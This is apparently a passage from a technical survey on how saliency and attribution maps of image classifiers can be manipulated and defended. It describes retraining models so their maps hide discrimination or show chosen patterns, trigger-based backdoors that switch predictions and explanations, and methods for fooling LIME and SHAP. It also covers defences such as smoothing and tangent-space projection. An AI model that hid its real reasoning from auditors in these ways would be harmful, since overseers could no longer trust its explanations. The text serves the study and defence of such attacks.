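Anders and colleagues prove that this works for curved data manifolds too. They assume that the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $d$ in the space of all $D$ pixel values, with $d$ much smaller than $D$, and that the classifier's derivatives are bounded. (The surface must also be closed, so that it includes its own limit points.) Then for any choice of target maps $t(x)$ there is another classifier $\tilde f$ that equals $f$ everywhere on the surface and satisfies

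$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial x_i} - t_i\right)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

for every image on the surface, once both maps have been scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5.

The proof uses coordinates that follow the surface near each image. Changing $d$ of them keeps a point on the surface, and the other $D-d$ measure how far the point lies off it. The new classifier adds a term to $f$ that multiplies each of these distances by the slope the attacker wants. The distances are zero on the surface, so the output there stays the same, but the slopes off the surface match the target. Only the $d$ slopes along the surface can be wrong, each by at most 1, which gives the bound $d/D$. The rest of the proof joins these local constructions into one smooth function. Similar proofs cover gradient times input and a basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation.

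The bound alone can be too weak to ensure that a map resembles its target. For FashionMNIST's 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothes, Anders and colleagues approximate the surface near each image with 30 dimensions, so the bound is 30/784, or about 0.04. A target with the value 0.5 on a tenth of the pixels and 0 elsewhere has a mean square of 0.025, so a blank map would also satisfy the bound.

The construction matches the target exactly in the other 754 directions, and an attacker can enlarge this part of the gradient until it dominates the rest, as the factor of 1,000 did for the bank. The attacker still can't reproduce the part of a target that lies along the data, so a map shaped like a natural change to the picture, for instance, would be difficult to fake.

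Real data don't lie exactly on a thin surface, since camera noise pushes images slightly off it in every direction. If $x_2$ in the example varied by up to 0.001, the term $10x_2$ would change the score by up to 0.01, which hardly matters, but $10{,}000x_2$ would change it by up to 10. The freedom to change the gradient is therefore large but limited. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable function exists, not that a particular network can represent it or that training will find it.

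The theorem covers three methods, and Anders and colleagues themselves propose a projected gradient that is the same for any two models that agree on the data. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) therefore overstate the theorem in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* when they describe it as a proof that no axiomatic post-hoc explanation method can reliably distinguish fair from unfair models.

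### The number 42 in every map

Anders and colleagues produced manipulated networks in practice by fine-tuning a copy of the original network. Their loss is similar to Heo's, except that the first term rewards agreement with the original's outputs instead of correct labels. The target map for every image was a picture of the number 42. They attacked the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The ranges in the table cover these four attacks.

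| | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original (%) | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
| Accuracy after manipulation (%) | 98.84–98.96 | 94.48–94.68 | 91.53–92.08 |
| Mean squared change in class probabilities | 0.0011–0.0013 | 0.00004–0.00015 | 0.0065–0.0093 |

On test images, the maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, and the 42 is easy to read in the published examples. Anders and colleagues reported a change in accuracy of about 0.2 per cent. That figure fits the two simpler data sets, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, and the class probabilities also changed more.

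Integrated gradients was no harder to manipulate than the plain gradient, and on CIFAR-10 the attack on it lowered accuracy by 0.85 points. Like SmoothGrad, this method averages many gradients, so it is doubtful that averaging alone protects a map. In the two-pixel example, averaging gives no protection, because the gradient of $\tilde f$ is (1, 10) everywhere, including on noisy copies of the image. The large loss of accuracy in the SmoothGrad experiment may have come from the larger task or from the indirect attack.

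All the images in these experiments were small, at most 32 by 32 pixels. On ImageNet, the evidence that models can be easily manipulated concerns mainly coarse maps such as Grad-CAM. It is therefore less certain that a developer could as easily put a chosen picture into the pixel-level maps of a large classifier.

### Maps that attract less attention

A map that always highlights the image border might arouse suspicion, so newer attacks are designed to avoid this. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, still move the map to the border, but they match its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, to that of normal maps. For DenseNet's 7-by-7 map, their target highlights 28 of the 49 cells, giving an entropy of $\ln 28 \approx 3.33$. Earlier work had found an average of 3.35 for some networks trained with guidance on where to look.

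The attack was tested on a seven-class task that separates real irises from printed, artificial and other irregular ones. In the published examples, the Grad-CAM maps of networks trained with the misleading target followed the border. These networks still scored 0.977 on average, no worse than the 0.972 for networks trained with regions that people had marked as relevant.

The ImageNet experiment compared the maps of 5,000 images before and after four networks were fine-tuned for one epoch. The table shows the mean squared change, with every map rescaled from 0 to 1. The contrast map applies Grad-CAM to the class score minus the average score of the other classes.

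| Map | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Contrast map | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Score-CAM | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

These numbers measure movement in any direction, so they don't show whether the maps reached the border, and an epoch of ordinary training might also have moved the maps somewhat. In the first two rows, the contrast map moved much less than Grad-CAM on three of the four networks. Because a shift shared by all the class scores cancels in the contrast map, this suggests that the fine-tuning worked partly through such a shift, which leaves the probabilities unchanged even for inputs away from the data. On ConvNeXt-Tiny the two maps moved about equally, so a shared shift can't be the main explanation there.

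An attacker can also train a model so that its maps change only when a small trigger pattern appears in the image. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) describes backdoored models that give correct predictions and ordinary maps on normal images, so a regulator who inspects one without knowing the trigger would find nothing wrong. When the trigger is present, the model switches to a prediction and a map that the attacker chose in advance. The map can hide the trigger, which might otherwise show up as a bright spot.

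Noppel also splits the attack into two steps, in which the attacker first poisons the training data so that a trigger changes the prediction, and later makes a separate small change to each image to adjust its map. The attacker needs to influence the training data but doesn't have to retrain the model to control its maps.

### Could the same happen to a learned mask?

Meaningful perturbation runs the classifier on blurred or greyed images instead of using the gradient at the original image. Many of these altered images lie off the data manifold, so a model could in principle treat them differently from photographs. The following is an argument about what an attacker could do, not an experimental result.

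A developer could hide that a classifier recognises horses by a source tag in the corner, as in the example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, by adding a component that detects artificial blur. The classifier would rely on the tag in ordinary photographs, but on the animal whenever the component detects blur. Blurring the tag would then leave the "horse" probability high, while blurring the animal would make it collapse, so the deletion game would mark the animal. Repeating the deletion would confirm the mask, because it would trigger the same component. Cropping the tag out would change the prediction, because it would not trigger the component.

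*Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes a similar construction for LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input. A random forest distinguishes the altered copies from real data, so that a biased classifier handles the real data and a harmless one handles the copies. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) had already shown this weakness in LIME and in SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

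Blur is harder to detect reliably than a flat grey patch because photographs often have out-of-focus backgrounds. A component that misclassified these as tampering would make the classifier less accurate. The mask search also needs useful derivatives at each step, so the switch between the two rules would have to be gradual enough to provide them.

Manipulating a mask also requires a larger change to the model than manipulating a gradient map. Suppose that the class probabilities of two models differ by at most $\eta$ on every altered image the search might use. Each mask's loss then differs by at most $\eta$ between the models, so the new model's best mask, when evaluated on the old model, has a loss at most $2\eta$ above the minimum. If $\eta$ is 0.01, the manipulated mask is within 0.02 of optimal for the original classifier, although it may look different if another mask was nearly as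 good. Gradients have no such guarantee, because tiny variations in the output can have steep slopes. An attacker who wants a mask that would explain the original model badly therefore has to change the class probabilities on altered images substantially. Lin and colleagues also derive upper bounds on how much removal-based maps can change when the model changes.

A short search found no experiment that retrains a model to control learned image masks. The Score-CAM results are fairly close, because Score-CAM weights a network's feature maps by the network's scores for partly hidden images. Score-CAM's attribution maps moved on all four networks, but this doesn't show that the networks learned to treat partly hidden images differently, because the feature maps may also have changed.

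*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) describes the closest deliberate attack. It alters models so that LIME gives uninformative explanations, hides the features behind an unfair decision, or produces a chosen explanation when a trigger appears. The attack works because a model can change its class probabilities without changing its final label. Fong and Vedaldi's masks also depend on class probabilities, so a model that keeps its labels on altered images could still mislead the mask search.

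## When a map is steered, is the map wrong or has the model changed?

The retrained networks in the previous section classified images much as before, but their maps highlighted different regions. This could mean that the maps became wrong, or that retraining changed the networks' slopes and the maps correctly show the new ones. The answer depends on what a map is supposed to show, and the researchers who first manipulated maps lean toward different answers.

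### A correct derivative and a wrong conclusion

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods they attacked. A gradient map measures how the score responds to tiny changes at one particular image. The attack alters the image slightly, and the maps before and after are each correct for their own image, so in their words the method is "doing what it is supposed to do". They attribute the change in the map to the network, whose gradients can differ greatly between two images that look the same.

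If they are right, the error lies in inferring "the network used this region" from "the score is sensitive here". Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that attribution methods describe mathematical properties of a model, and that reading those properties as "importance" needs separate justification. Ghorbani and colleagues still think fragility limits how far people can trust maps, but they don't call the maps meaningless, just as adversarial examples don't make neural networks useless.

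Heo and colleagues call a steered map a "wrong" interpretation and want stability under retraining to be an indispensable criterion for any attribution method. They call for more robust methods, but don't go as far as saying that a method explains nothing if someone can choose its output without changing the model's answers.

The table applies the defence of the gradient to the manipulations described so far.

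| Manipulation | What the gradient correctly reports | What a viewer may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| small change to the image | the slopes at the altered image | the network relies on a different region than it does for the original |
| same function added to every class score | the slopes of the altered score | the added function affects the prediction |
| retraining that keeps the answers on ordinary images | slopes that lead off the data manifold | pixels with steep slopes matter in ordinary photographs |
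| attack that also changes the prediction | the slopes of the new class's score | the new prediction has ordinary grounds |

The defence that the map is still correct works best when the attack changes the image. For the classifier whose score is the larger of two pixel values, the gradient identifies the pixel that sets the score both before and after the attack. A viewer is mistaken only if they conclude that the classifier depends on that pixel and not the other.

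This explanation works less well for changes to the model. The bank's loan model, with its huge weights for income and taxes, is linear, so its slopes are the same everywhere and it isn't fragile. The map shows the weights correctly, but the discrimination still isn't visible in it, because the map describes changes to applicants who don't exist, such as someone whose taxes change while their income doesn't.

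Saying that a method correctly reports what it reports is also a weak defence, because every method correctly computes its own formula, even guided backpropagation, whose result isn't a derivative. The defence only helps if somebody needs to know what the formula measures. The input gradient is useful to someone who wants to know what a very small change to the input would do, but doctors and regulators are rarely asking that.

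A method that can be steered can still explain something about a model. An attacker who makes small changes to an image can't produce every map, and one who retrains a model can't change its gradient along the data manifold without changing its outputs there. Stability also can't be the only standard for judging a method, because one that drew the same map for every model would be impossible to manipulate but would explain nothing about any of them.

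The comparison with adversarial examples is less reassuring than it seems, though. A classifier's accuracy on test images shows that its predictions are usually right when nobody interferes. Ordinary photographs don't come with correct maps to compare against, so we have no equivalent measure of how often maps are right.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

One way to test whether a map is wrong is to remove the pixels it ranks highest and measure how much the output falls. Heo and colleagues ran this test on a DenseNet-121 that they had retrained so that its Grad-CAM maps gave lower scores to the cells they originally ranked highest. This attack succeeded on 98.3% of images and lowered top-1 accuracy from 74.4% to 73.1%.

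One experiment removed pixels from 10,000 validation images in the order given by the original network's map, in the order given by the steered map, and at random. Removing pixels in the original map's order lowered the outputs of the original and retrained networks almost identically. Removing them in the steered map's order lowered both outputs less than random removal did.

So the retrained network still seems to depend on much the same regions as before, even though its map has changed, and the steered map highlights regions that matter less than random ones. A viewer who takes a bright region to be important would expect removing it to matter, even if someone defending Grad-CAM as a formula could argue that it was never meant to predict the effect of removing pixels.

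The worse-than-random result is partly a product of the attack, which pushed importance away from the cells that the original map ranked highest. If those cells matter, the steered order reaches them late. The close match between the two networks under the original order is more informative. Heo and colleagues report this check for only one of their 24 manipulated networks, so it doesn't show whether the networks with maps in the frame, or with swapped maps, also still rely on the same parts of the image as before.

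Removal creates images unlike any the network was trained on. As Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) point out in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, a change in performance after such edits can't be conclusively attributed to the quality of the map. Random removal may also scatter holes across the image, which could disturb a network more than a few compact holes and make random removal a hard baseline to beat. Comparing the two networks under the original order is safer because both receive the same damaged images, but retraining may also have changed how a network reacts to damage.

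Zhou and colleagues say that saturation can also mislead removal tests. If either of two features is enough for the prediction, removing the first doesn't change the prediction, so the test wrongly labels that feature as useless.

Remove-and-retrain avoids the strange images by training a new network on pictures with the pixels already removed. Zhou and colleagues also object to this, because retraining measures how much information the remaining pixels contain, not what the original network used. If the original network uses only feature A, but a new network trained without A reaches the same accuracy with feature B, a map that correctly marked A would fail the test.

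### When a steered mask passes its own check

A deletion mask marks a region whose removal should lower the class probability. Anyone can test this by repeating the deletion, so a mask can be wrong in a way that a correctly computed gradient can't. If the search for the mask stopped too early, or an attack disrupted it, blurring the region may leave the probability high, which shows that the mask is wrong.

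A steered mask can still pass the test if the search converged on a good solution. This would happen if Zhang and colleagues' attack had put the evidence for the wrong class inside the chosen patch. The mask would then be correct for the altered image but would show little about how the classifier recognises that class in ordinary photographs.

A mask can also pass the check without being the only good one. With the classifier that scores an image by its larger pixel value, an attacker can change which of two nearly equal pixels a preservation mask keeps, and either mask passes. But neither mask shows that the image has two bright pixels and that either one is enough for the score.

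If a classifier needs both of two regions, a deletion mask over either one meets the deletion criterion and suggests that the prediction depended on that region alone.

If a model treats blurred images differently from photographs, like the hypothetical horse classifier in the previous section, even a perfect score on the check gives no information about how the model handles photographs. A mask is therefore more useful than a gradient and easier to test, but its result applies only to one image and one kind of deletion.

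### Maps of networks that know nothing

Several experiments have tested maps that nobody manipulated. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) removed what a network had learned, which destroyed its predictions, and checked whether the map changed. If the map stays the same, it can't help anyone find errors in the network. The attacks above instead change the map while keeping the predictions.

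"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and moving down block by block until all the weights were random. It also randomised each layer separately, leaving the others trained. The networks were Inception v3 on ImageNet and smaller ones on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

| Method | Map after the weights become random | Result |
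|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | changes | passes |
| Grad-CAM | changes | passes |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes | fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | hardly changes | fails |
| Gradient times input | outline stays, signs change | mixed |
| Integrated gradients | outline stays, signs change | mixed |

(Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add detail.)

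The mixed results depend heavily on how the maps are displayed. In the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. The map's rank correlation with the original stayed high when they compared absolute values, but with the signs included it dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods copy the picture's contrasts into the map whatever the gradient is, so a viewer could mistake features of the photograph for evidence about the network.

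In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the integrated gradients map for a legitimate explanation.

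Adebayo and colleagues partly explain why the attribution map of a network with random weights can show a recognisable object. They consider a single convolutional layer that applies one 3-by-3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLU units and adds them up. Each pixel away from the border feeds into nine units, and its derivative is the sum of the filter weights for the units that are on. In a uniform area all nine are on or all nine are off, so every pixel there gets the same value. At an edge some are on and some are off, so the value differs, and even a random filter traces edges. An edge detector, which involves no classifier, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the attribution maps.

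Failing the test is much more informative than passing it, because a method that returned new random noise for every network would pass. Grad-CAM passed, yet Heo and colleagues still moved its maps to the edge of the image, so they want their own criterion used as well.

The failures also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the weight test on images with more than one object, where only one object determines the label. The correct region of the same picture therefore differs between a network trained to recognise the digit and one trained to recognise the shape. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, because their maps focused on the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. The paper concludes that randomisation tests give no reason to prefer one method over the other. A picture with a single object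 may be a poor test because a map that merely traces edges will land on that object anyway. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't explain away maps that hardly change when all of a network's learned weights are randomised.

### A bright block with no information

The input gradient can pass the randomisation test and still be a poor guide to what a network uses. Shah and colleagues built a data set, BlockMNIST, to test this on images where the part that determines the class is known. Each image consists of two 28-by-28-pixel blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same square pattern of lines in every image.

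The networks reached 99.99% test accuracy, and setting the patterned block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Yet in ordinarily trained networks, a ResNet-18 and a simpler fully connected network, the gradient maps highlighted the patterned block as well as the digit. In networks trained to resist adversarial changes (adversarial training), the maps highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the networks' gradients highlight every place where a digit might appear, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top of the image. The ordinary networks' maps then highlighted the digit and not the pattern.

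An example with five pixels makes the effect concrete. Suppose one pixel is 1 or −1, the other four are 0, and the class is the sign of the nonzero pixel. Network A adds up the five pixels. Network B applies this function to each pixel before adding:

$$h(x) = 2\max(x - 0.5,\, 0) - 2\max(-x - 0.5,\, 0)$$

| For the image (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
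| Lowest output if each pixel may change by 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.3 |

The networks give the same answer for every image in the data, but only B's map singles out the pixel that carries the information. As with the retrained models, the data do not determine the slopes in the other directions. Here, though, ordinary training can produce A's slopes without an attacker. The last row suggests why adversarial training helps. Small changes to the four empty pixels add up and flip network A's answer but do not affect network B's, so training against such changes rules out A's solution.

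Shah and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment with ten pixels, only five of which could carry the signal. An ordinary network with one hidden layer gave all five equal weight, whereas one trained to withstand changes of 0.35 highlighted the right pixel. They also proved a theorem about very wide networks of this kind, for data with $d$ blocks where the signal appears in one of the first $d/2$ and the noise is small. They showed that some classifier with the largest possible margin has a loss gradient that, for every image, has equal length in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in the rest. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it produces a classifier with the largest margin. The theorem doesn't show that every such classifier leaks, and real photographs are far more complicated than this data.

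The derivative is still correct. Adding a faint stroke to the patterned block probably would change the score a little, because a digit could have been there. Zhou and colleagues also note that a model can legitimately use the absence of a feature. If a network detects digits in both places, the absence of a digit in one of them is informative, and setting the pattern to zero doesn't change that absence. So the bright patterned block may reflect something real about how the network detects digits, but it still misleads anyone who expects the map to show where this image's evidence is.

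Real photographs have no labelled blocks, so Shah and colleagues used remove-and-retrain. They trained some new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients and others on images that kept only those with the smallest, then compared their accuracies. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the *smallest* gradients gave higher accuracy whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. With fully connected networks, the gradient rankings were better than random on pictures of house numbers but mostly no better than random on FashionMNIST. The gradients of adversarially trained networks ranked pixels in the right order on all four data sets.

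A gradient map can indicate roughly where an object is and still rank individual pixels badly, so these results need not contradict the decent localisation scores of gradient maps. Zhou and colleagues' objection to retraining also applies here, since the new networks may use information that the original one did not use.

### Forcing the network to use a known feature

Zhou and colleagues designed a test that doesn't rely on removal. They randomly labeled photographs of easily confused bird species, so that nothing about the birds could predict the label. Then they altered part of every image in one class by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network that scores well above 50% on new images must be using the alteration, so a correct map should put nearly all its weight on the altered region.

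The random labels are essential. In an earlier test, other researchers used images whose background alone revealed whether the animal was a dog or a bird, and they treated the background as the correct region. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could also score highly on the animal alone, so nobody could be sure which of the two it used.

They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks and kept the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five methods they tested (the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently concentrated its weight on the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its weight inside regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that a uniform map would place there.

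As a network's accuracy rose during training, it had to rely more on the alteration, but the weight the maps placed on the alteration rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks. SHAP also handled visible watermarks better than faint ones, although people need maps most for artefacts they can't easily spot. For the other methods, making an alteration more visible didn't consistently raise its weight. The methods often did worse on images without the watermark than on images with it, because the network's evidence in those images is the watermark's absence, which a heatmap can't show well.

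Zhou and colleagues advise developers to test an attribution method on a network that must use a known feature before trusting it on the real network. Their test used artificial artefacts in a two-class task, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other networks.

### Pictures that cannot affect the score

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, cut the connection between parts of the image and the output. They placed four photographs in a two-by-two grid, passed each through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classification head. The class score of the top-left photograph then depends on that photograph alone, so any importance that a map assigns to the other three must be wrong. They put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner to test whether maps would wrongly assign importance to it.

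The evaluation covered 2,000 maps per method on VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Gradient-based methods were almost perfect because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph can't change the score. RISE gave good maps for about half the images and noisy ones for the rest.

Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted both photographs of the class. It averages the gradient over each feature map, which discards the information about which photograph the gradient came from. Ghorbani and colleagues' defence of the gradient doesn't apply here, because the bottom-right photograph had no influence on the score, through small changes or large ones. The method itself therefore misleads a viewer who takes the highlight as a sign of sensitivity.

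The gradient's success here is narrow, however. When Rao and colleagues left the four photographs connected, gradient-based methods produced noisy pixel-level maps, with positive values nearly as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. Some of the positive values outside may be accurate, because two breeds of dog share features and a photograph of one can raise the other's score. With everything connected, nobody can tell a faithful highlight from an error. The disconnected version also can't be used to judge how a map distributes importance within the correct photograph.

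Rao and colleagues didn't test learned masks. In principle, an optimal deletion mask should exclude the disconnected photographs, because blurring them can't lower the probability and increases the area penalty. But the smoothness penalty and enlarging the mask from a coarse grid could still spread it across the border.

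## What makes the maps harder to manipulate?

Researchers have tried to make the maps harder to manipulate by computing them differently, training the model differently, and comparing several maps. Most of these defences address changes to the image, and few address changes to the model. An attacker who knows about a defence can attack the defended map directly, so showing that a defence stops earlier attacks isn't enough.

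| Defence | What it changes | Manipulation it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth the map | the computation of the map | changes to the image | less specific maps, sometimes 10 to 50 passes |
| Project the map onto the data manifold | the computation of the map | changes to the model | estimating the manifold |
| Train for stable maps | the model's weights | changes to the image | longer training, sometimes lower accuracy |
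| Certify individual pixels | the computation of the map | changes to the image | about 100 maps per image |
| Compare several methods | the number of maps | both | more computation, false alarms |

### Smoothing the map

SmoothGrad averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of an image:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each $\epsilon_i$ is an array of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) designed *SmoothGrad* to make maps easier to read, not to protect them from attackers. They suspected that gradient maps look noisy because the derivatives fluctuate with tiny changes to the image. In one test, they followed a pixel's derivatives along a short path between two images that looked identical. The derivatives changed sharply, although the network classified every image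 on the path correctly. If that is typical, the average of the derivatives over nearby images describes the network better than the derivatives at a single image.

Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye and left open whether the noise they removed from the maps was a true feature of the network.

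Dombrowski and colleagues propose a similar remedy, beta-smoothing, which doesn't use random noise. The original ReLU network still makes the prediction, but a copy with softplus units and $\beta$ around 1 produces the map. Their attack used the same substitution with a higher $\beta$ to search for manipulated images. The limit in their curvature theorem is proportional to $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ tightens it.

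They also prove that, for a network with one ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, with a certain bell-shaped noise, gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit. For deeper networks, they observe only that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

The classifier $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows both the benefit and the drawback. The values in the SmoothGrad column are averages over very many noisy copies of the input, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15.

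| Image | Plain gradient | Beta-smoothing, $\beta = 1$ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.001, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5002, 0.4998) | (0.502, 0.498) |
| (1, 1.001) | (0, 1) | (0.4998, 0.5002) | (0.498, 0.502) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) | (0.69, 0.31) | (1.00, 0.00) |

For the two nearly identical images, the smoothed maps hardly differ. They no longer identify the pixel that sets the score, but they show that the two pixels are about equally important. The last row shows a drawback of beta-smoothing, which gives 31% of the importance to a dark pixel that would have to brighten by 0.8 before it affected the score. SmoothGrad doesn't do this here because its noise is rarely large enough to brighten the pixel that much, but it would with stronger noise.

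Too much smoothing can make a map uninformative about the image. In a network made only of softplus units, the slope of every unit approaches a constant as $\beta$ approaches zero, so every image ends up with the same map, as in a linear classifier. Nobody could manipulate that map by changing the image, because it would no longer depend on the image. Dombrowski and colleagues also noticed that gradient maps at low $\beta$ look more like those of guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. The resemblance is a mild reason for concern, since guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

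Lowering $\beta$ on the manipulated images restored the original maps for all six methods that Dombrowski and colleagues had attacked. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. However, those images had been made to alter unsmoothed maps.

They therefore ran 100 targeted attacks directly on smoothed maps, using a $\beta$ of 0.8 for beta-smoothing and ten noisy copies for SmoothGrad. These maps resembled their targets less than unsmoothed maps did after an attack, although the attacks changed the images about as much or more. The two kinds of smoothing gave similar protection, but beta-smoothing needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

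This is good evidence that smoothing makes it harder for an attacker to reproduce a chosen target map. It is weaker evidence that smoothing hinders an attacker who would accept any misleading map, because the experiments measured similarity to the target. Most of the attacks on beta-smoothed maps also ran for fewer steps than those on ordinary maps, 200 or 500 instead of 500 or 1,500. A longer attack might have got closer to the target, although a smoother problem may need fewer steps.

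Smoothing is less reliable against changes to the model. Averaging didn't help with the retrained two-pixel classifier $x_1 + 10x_2$. Heo and colleagues presented evidence that SmoothGrad maps resist retraining, but the attack they used was aimed at the plain gradient.

### Removing the slopes that the data leave free

Anders and colleagues' theorem showed how freely a developer can choose a model's slopes off the data manifold, so their defence leaves those slopes out of the map. At each image they keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold:

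$$\hat g(x) = P_x \nabla f(x), \qquad P_x = \sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i q_i^T$$

The vectors $q_1, \dots, q_d$ have length 1, are at right angles to each other and span the directions in which the image can change and still resemble the data. These directions form the tangent space, which gives tangent-space projection its name. The projected map depends only on how the model's output changes along the manifold, so two models that agree everywhere on the manifold have identical projected maps.

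In the bank's loan model, for example, taxes are always 40% of income, so any change in income must come with a change in taxes 40% as large.

| Map | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Either model after projection | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 |

Projection restores gender's share of the map to 88%, so the discrimination is visible again. The projected map differs slightly from the unmanipulated model's map, which gives taxes no weight. The effects of taxes and income can't be separated using the data, so the projection spreads the weight over both.

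The tangent space is unknown for images, so Anders and colleagues estimate it. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they fit a flat surface through the image's nearest neighbours in the training set and use the directions within that surface as the $q_i$.

This fails on CIFAR-10, where a photograph's nearest neighbours show different scenes rather than slight variations of the same one. For this dataset, they train an autoencoder for each class, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then decodes it back into an image. Small changes to the code produce small, plausible changes to the decoded image. The directions in which the image changes most become the $q_i$.

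Anders and colleagues had retrained models so that their maps displayed the number 42. Projecting these maps made them look much like the projected maps of the original models. The researchers then trained new models with the projected map in the attacker's loss. These models' projected maps were considerably harder to steer towards the 42 than unprojected maps, even when the researchers raised the weight of the map term from 4 to 9.

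So the defence held up against an attacker who knew about it, though on small images. Estimating the tangent spaces for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. Anders and colleagues said that doing the same for ImageNet would be challenging and take a lot of computation, and they left it to future work.

A small error in the estimated manifold can greatly change the projected map. If an auditor of the manipulated loan model believes that the tax rate is 41% instead of 40%, the projected map becomes about (0.9, −8.5, −3.5), and gender's share drops from 88% to 7%. The manipulated slopes are so large that even a small part of them remaining after the projection can dominate the map. An attacker who knew how the auditor estimates the manifold could exploit those errors.

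Projection also doesn't guarantee that the map will withstand changes to the image. A manipulated photograph usually lies slightly off the manifold, and the classifier's gradient along the manifold may be different there than at the original photograph.

### Training networks to have stable maps

A network's designers can also try to make its maps stable in advance. The most direct way is to attack the map during training and penalise the change:

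$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f_w(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(g(f_w, x),\ g(f_w, x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss and $y$ is the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack that Ghorbani and colleagues introduced, which the network now learns to resist. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed early training objectives of this kind for integrated gradients.

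An alternative is to penalise curvature, which doesn't require running attacks. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that if the norm of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, never exceeds $H^*$, then a change $\delta$ to the image changes the gradient by at most $H^*\|\delta\|$. Unlike the earlier curvature theorem, this limit doesn't require the classifier's output to stay constant. They therefore add the squared norm of the Hessian to the training loss.

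Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per pixel value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. They estimate it with a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\|H\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\|Hv\|^2$$

The left side is the sum of all squared entries of the Hessian. Taking the dot product of the gradient and $v$ gives a single number, and differentiating that number with one more backward pass gives $Hv$. The average over several random vectors approximates the exact value. The 2022 paper *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* describes the exact penalty as infeasible for images and uses it only on three tabular datasets. Its own method trains networks to keep the ranking of their top features stable.

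Dombrowski and colleagues also prove that smaller weights and smoother units lower the limit on the Hessian, so they combine the penalty with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) and softplus units. On CIFAR-10, these techniques kept the maps of noisy images much closer to the original maps, especially when all three were used together. But the main test used random noise, which is easier to resist than an attacker who searches for the worst change.

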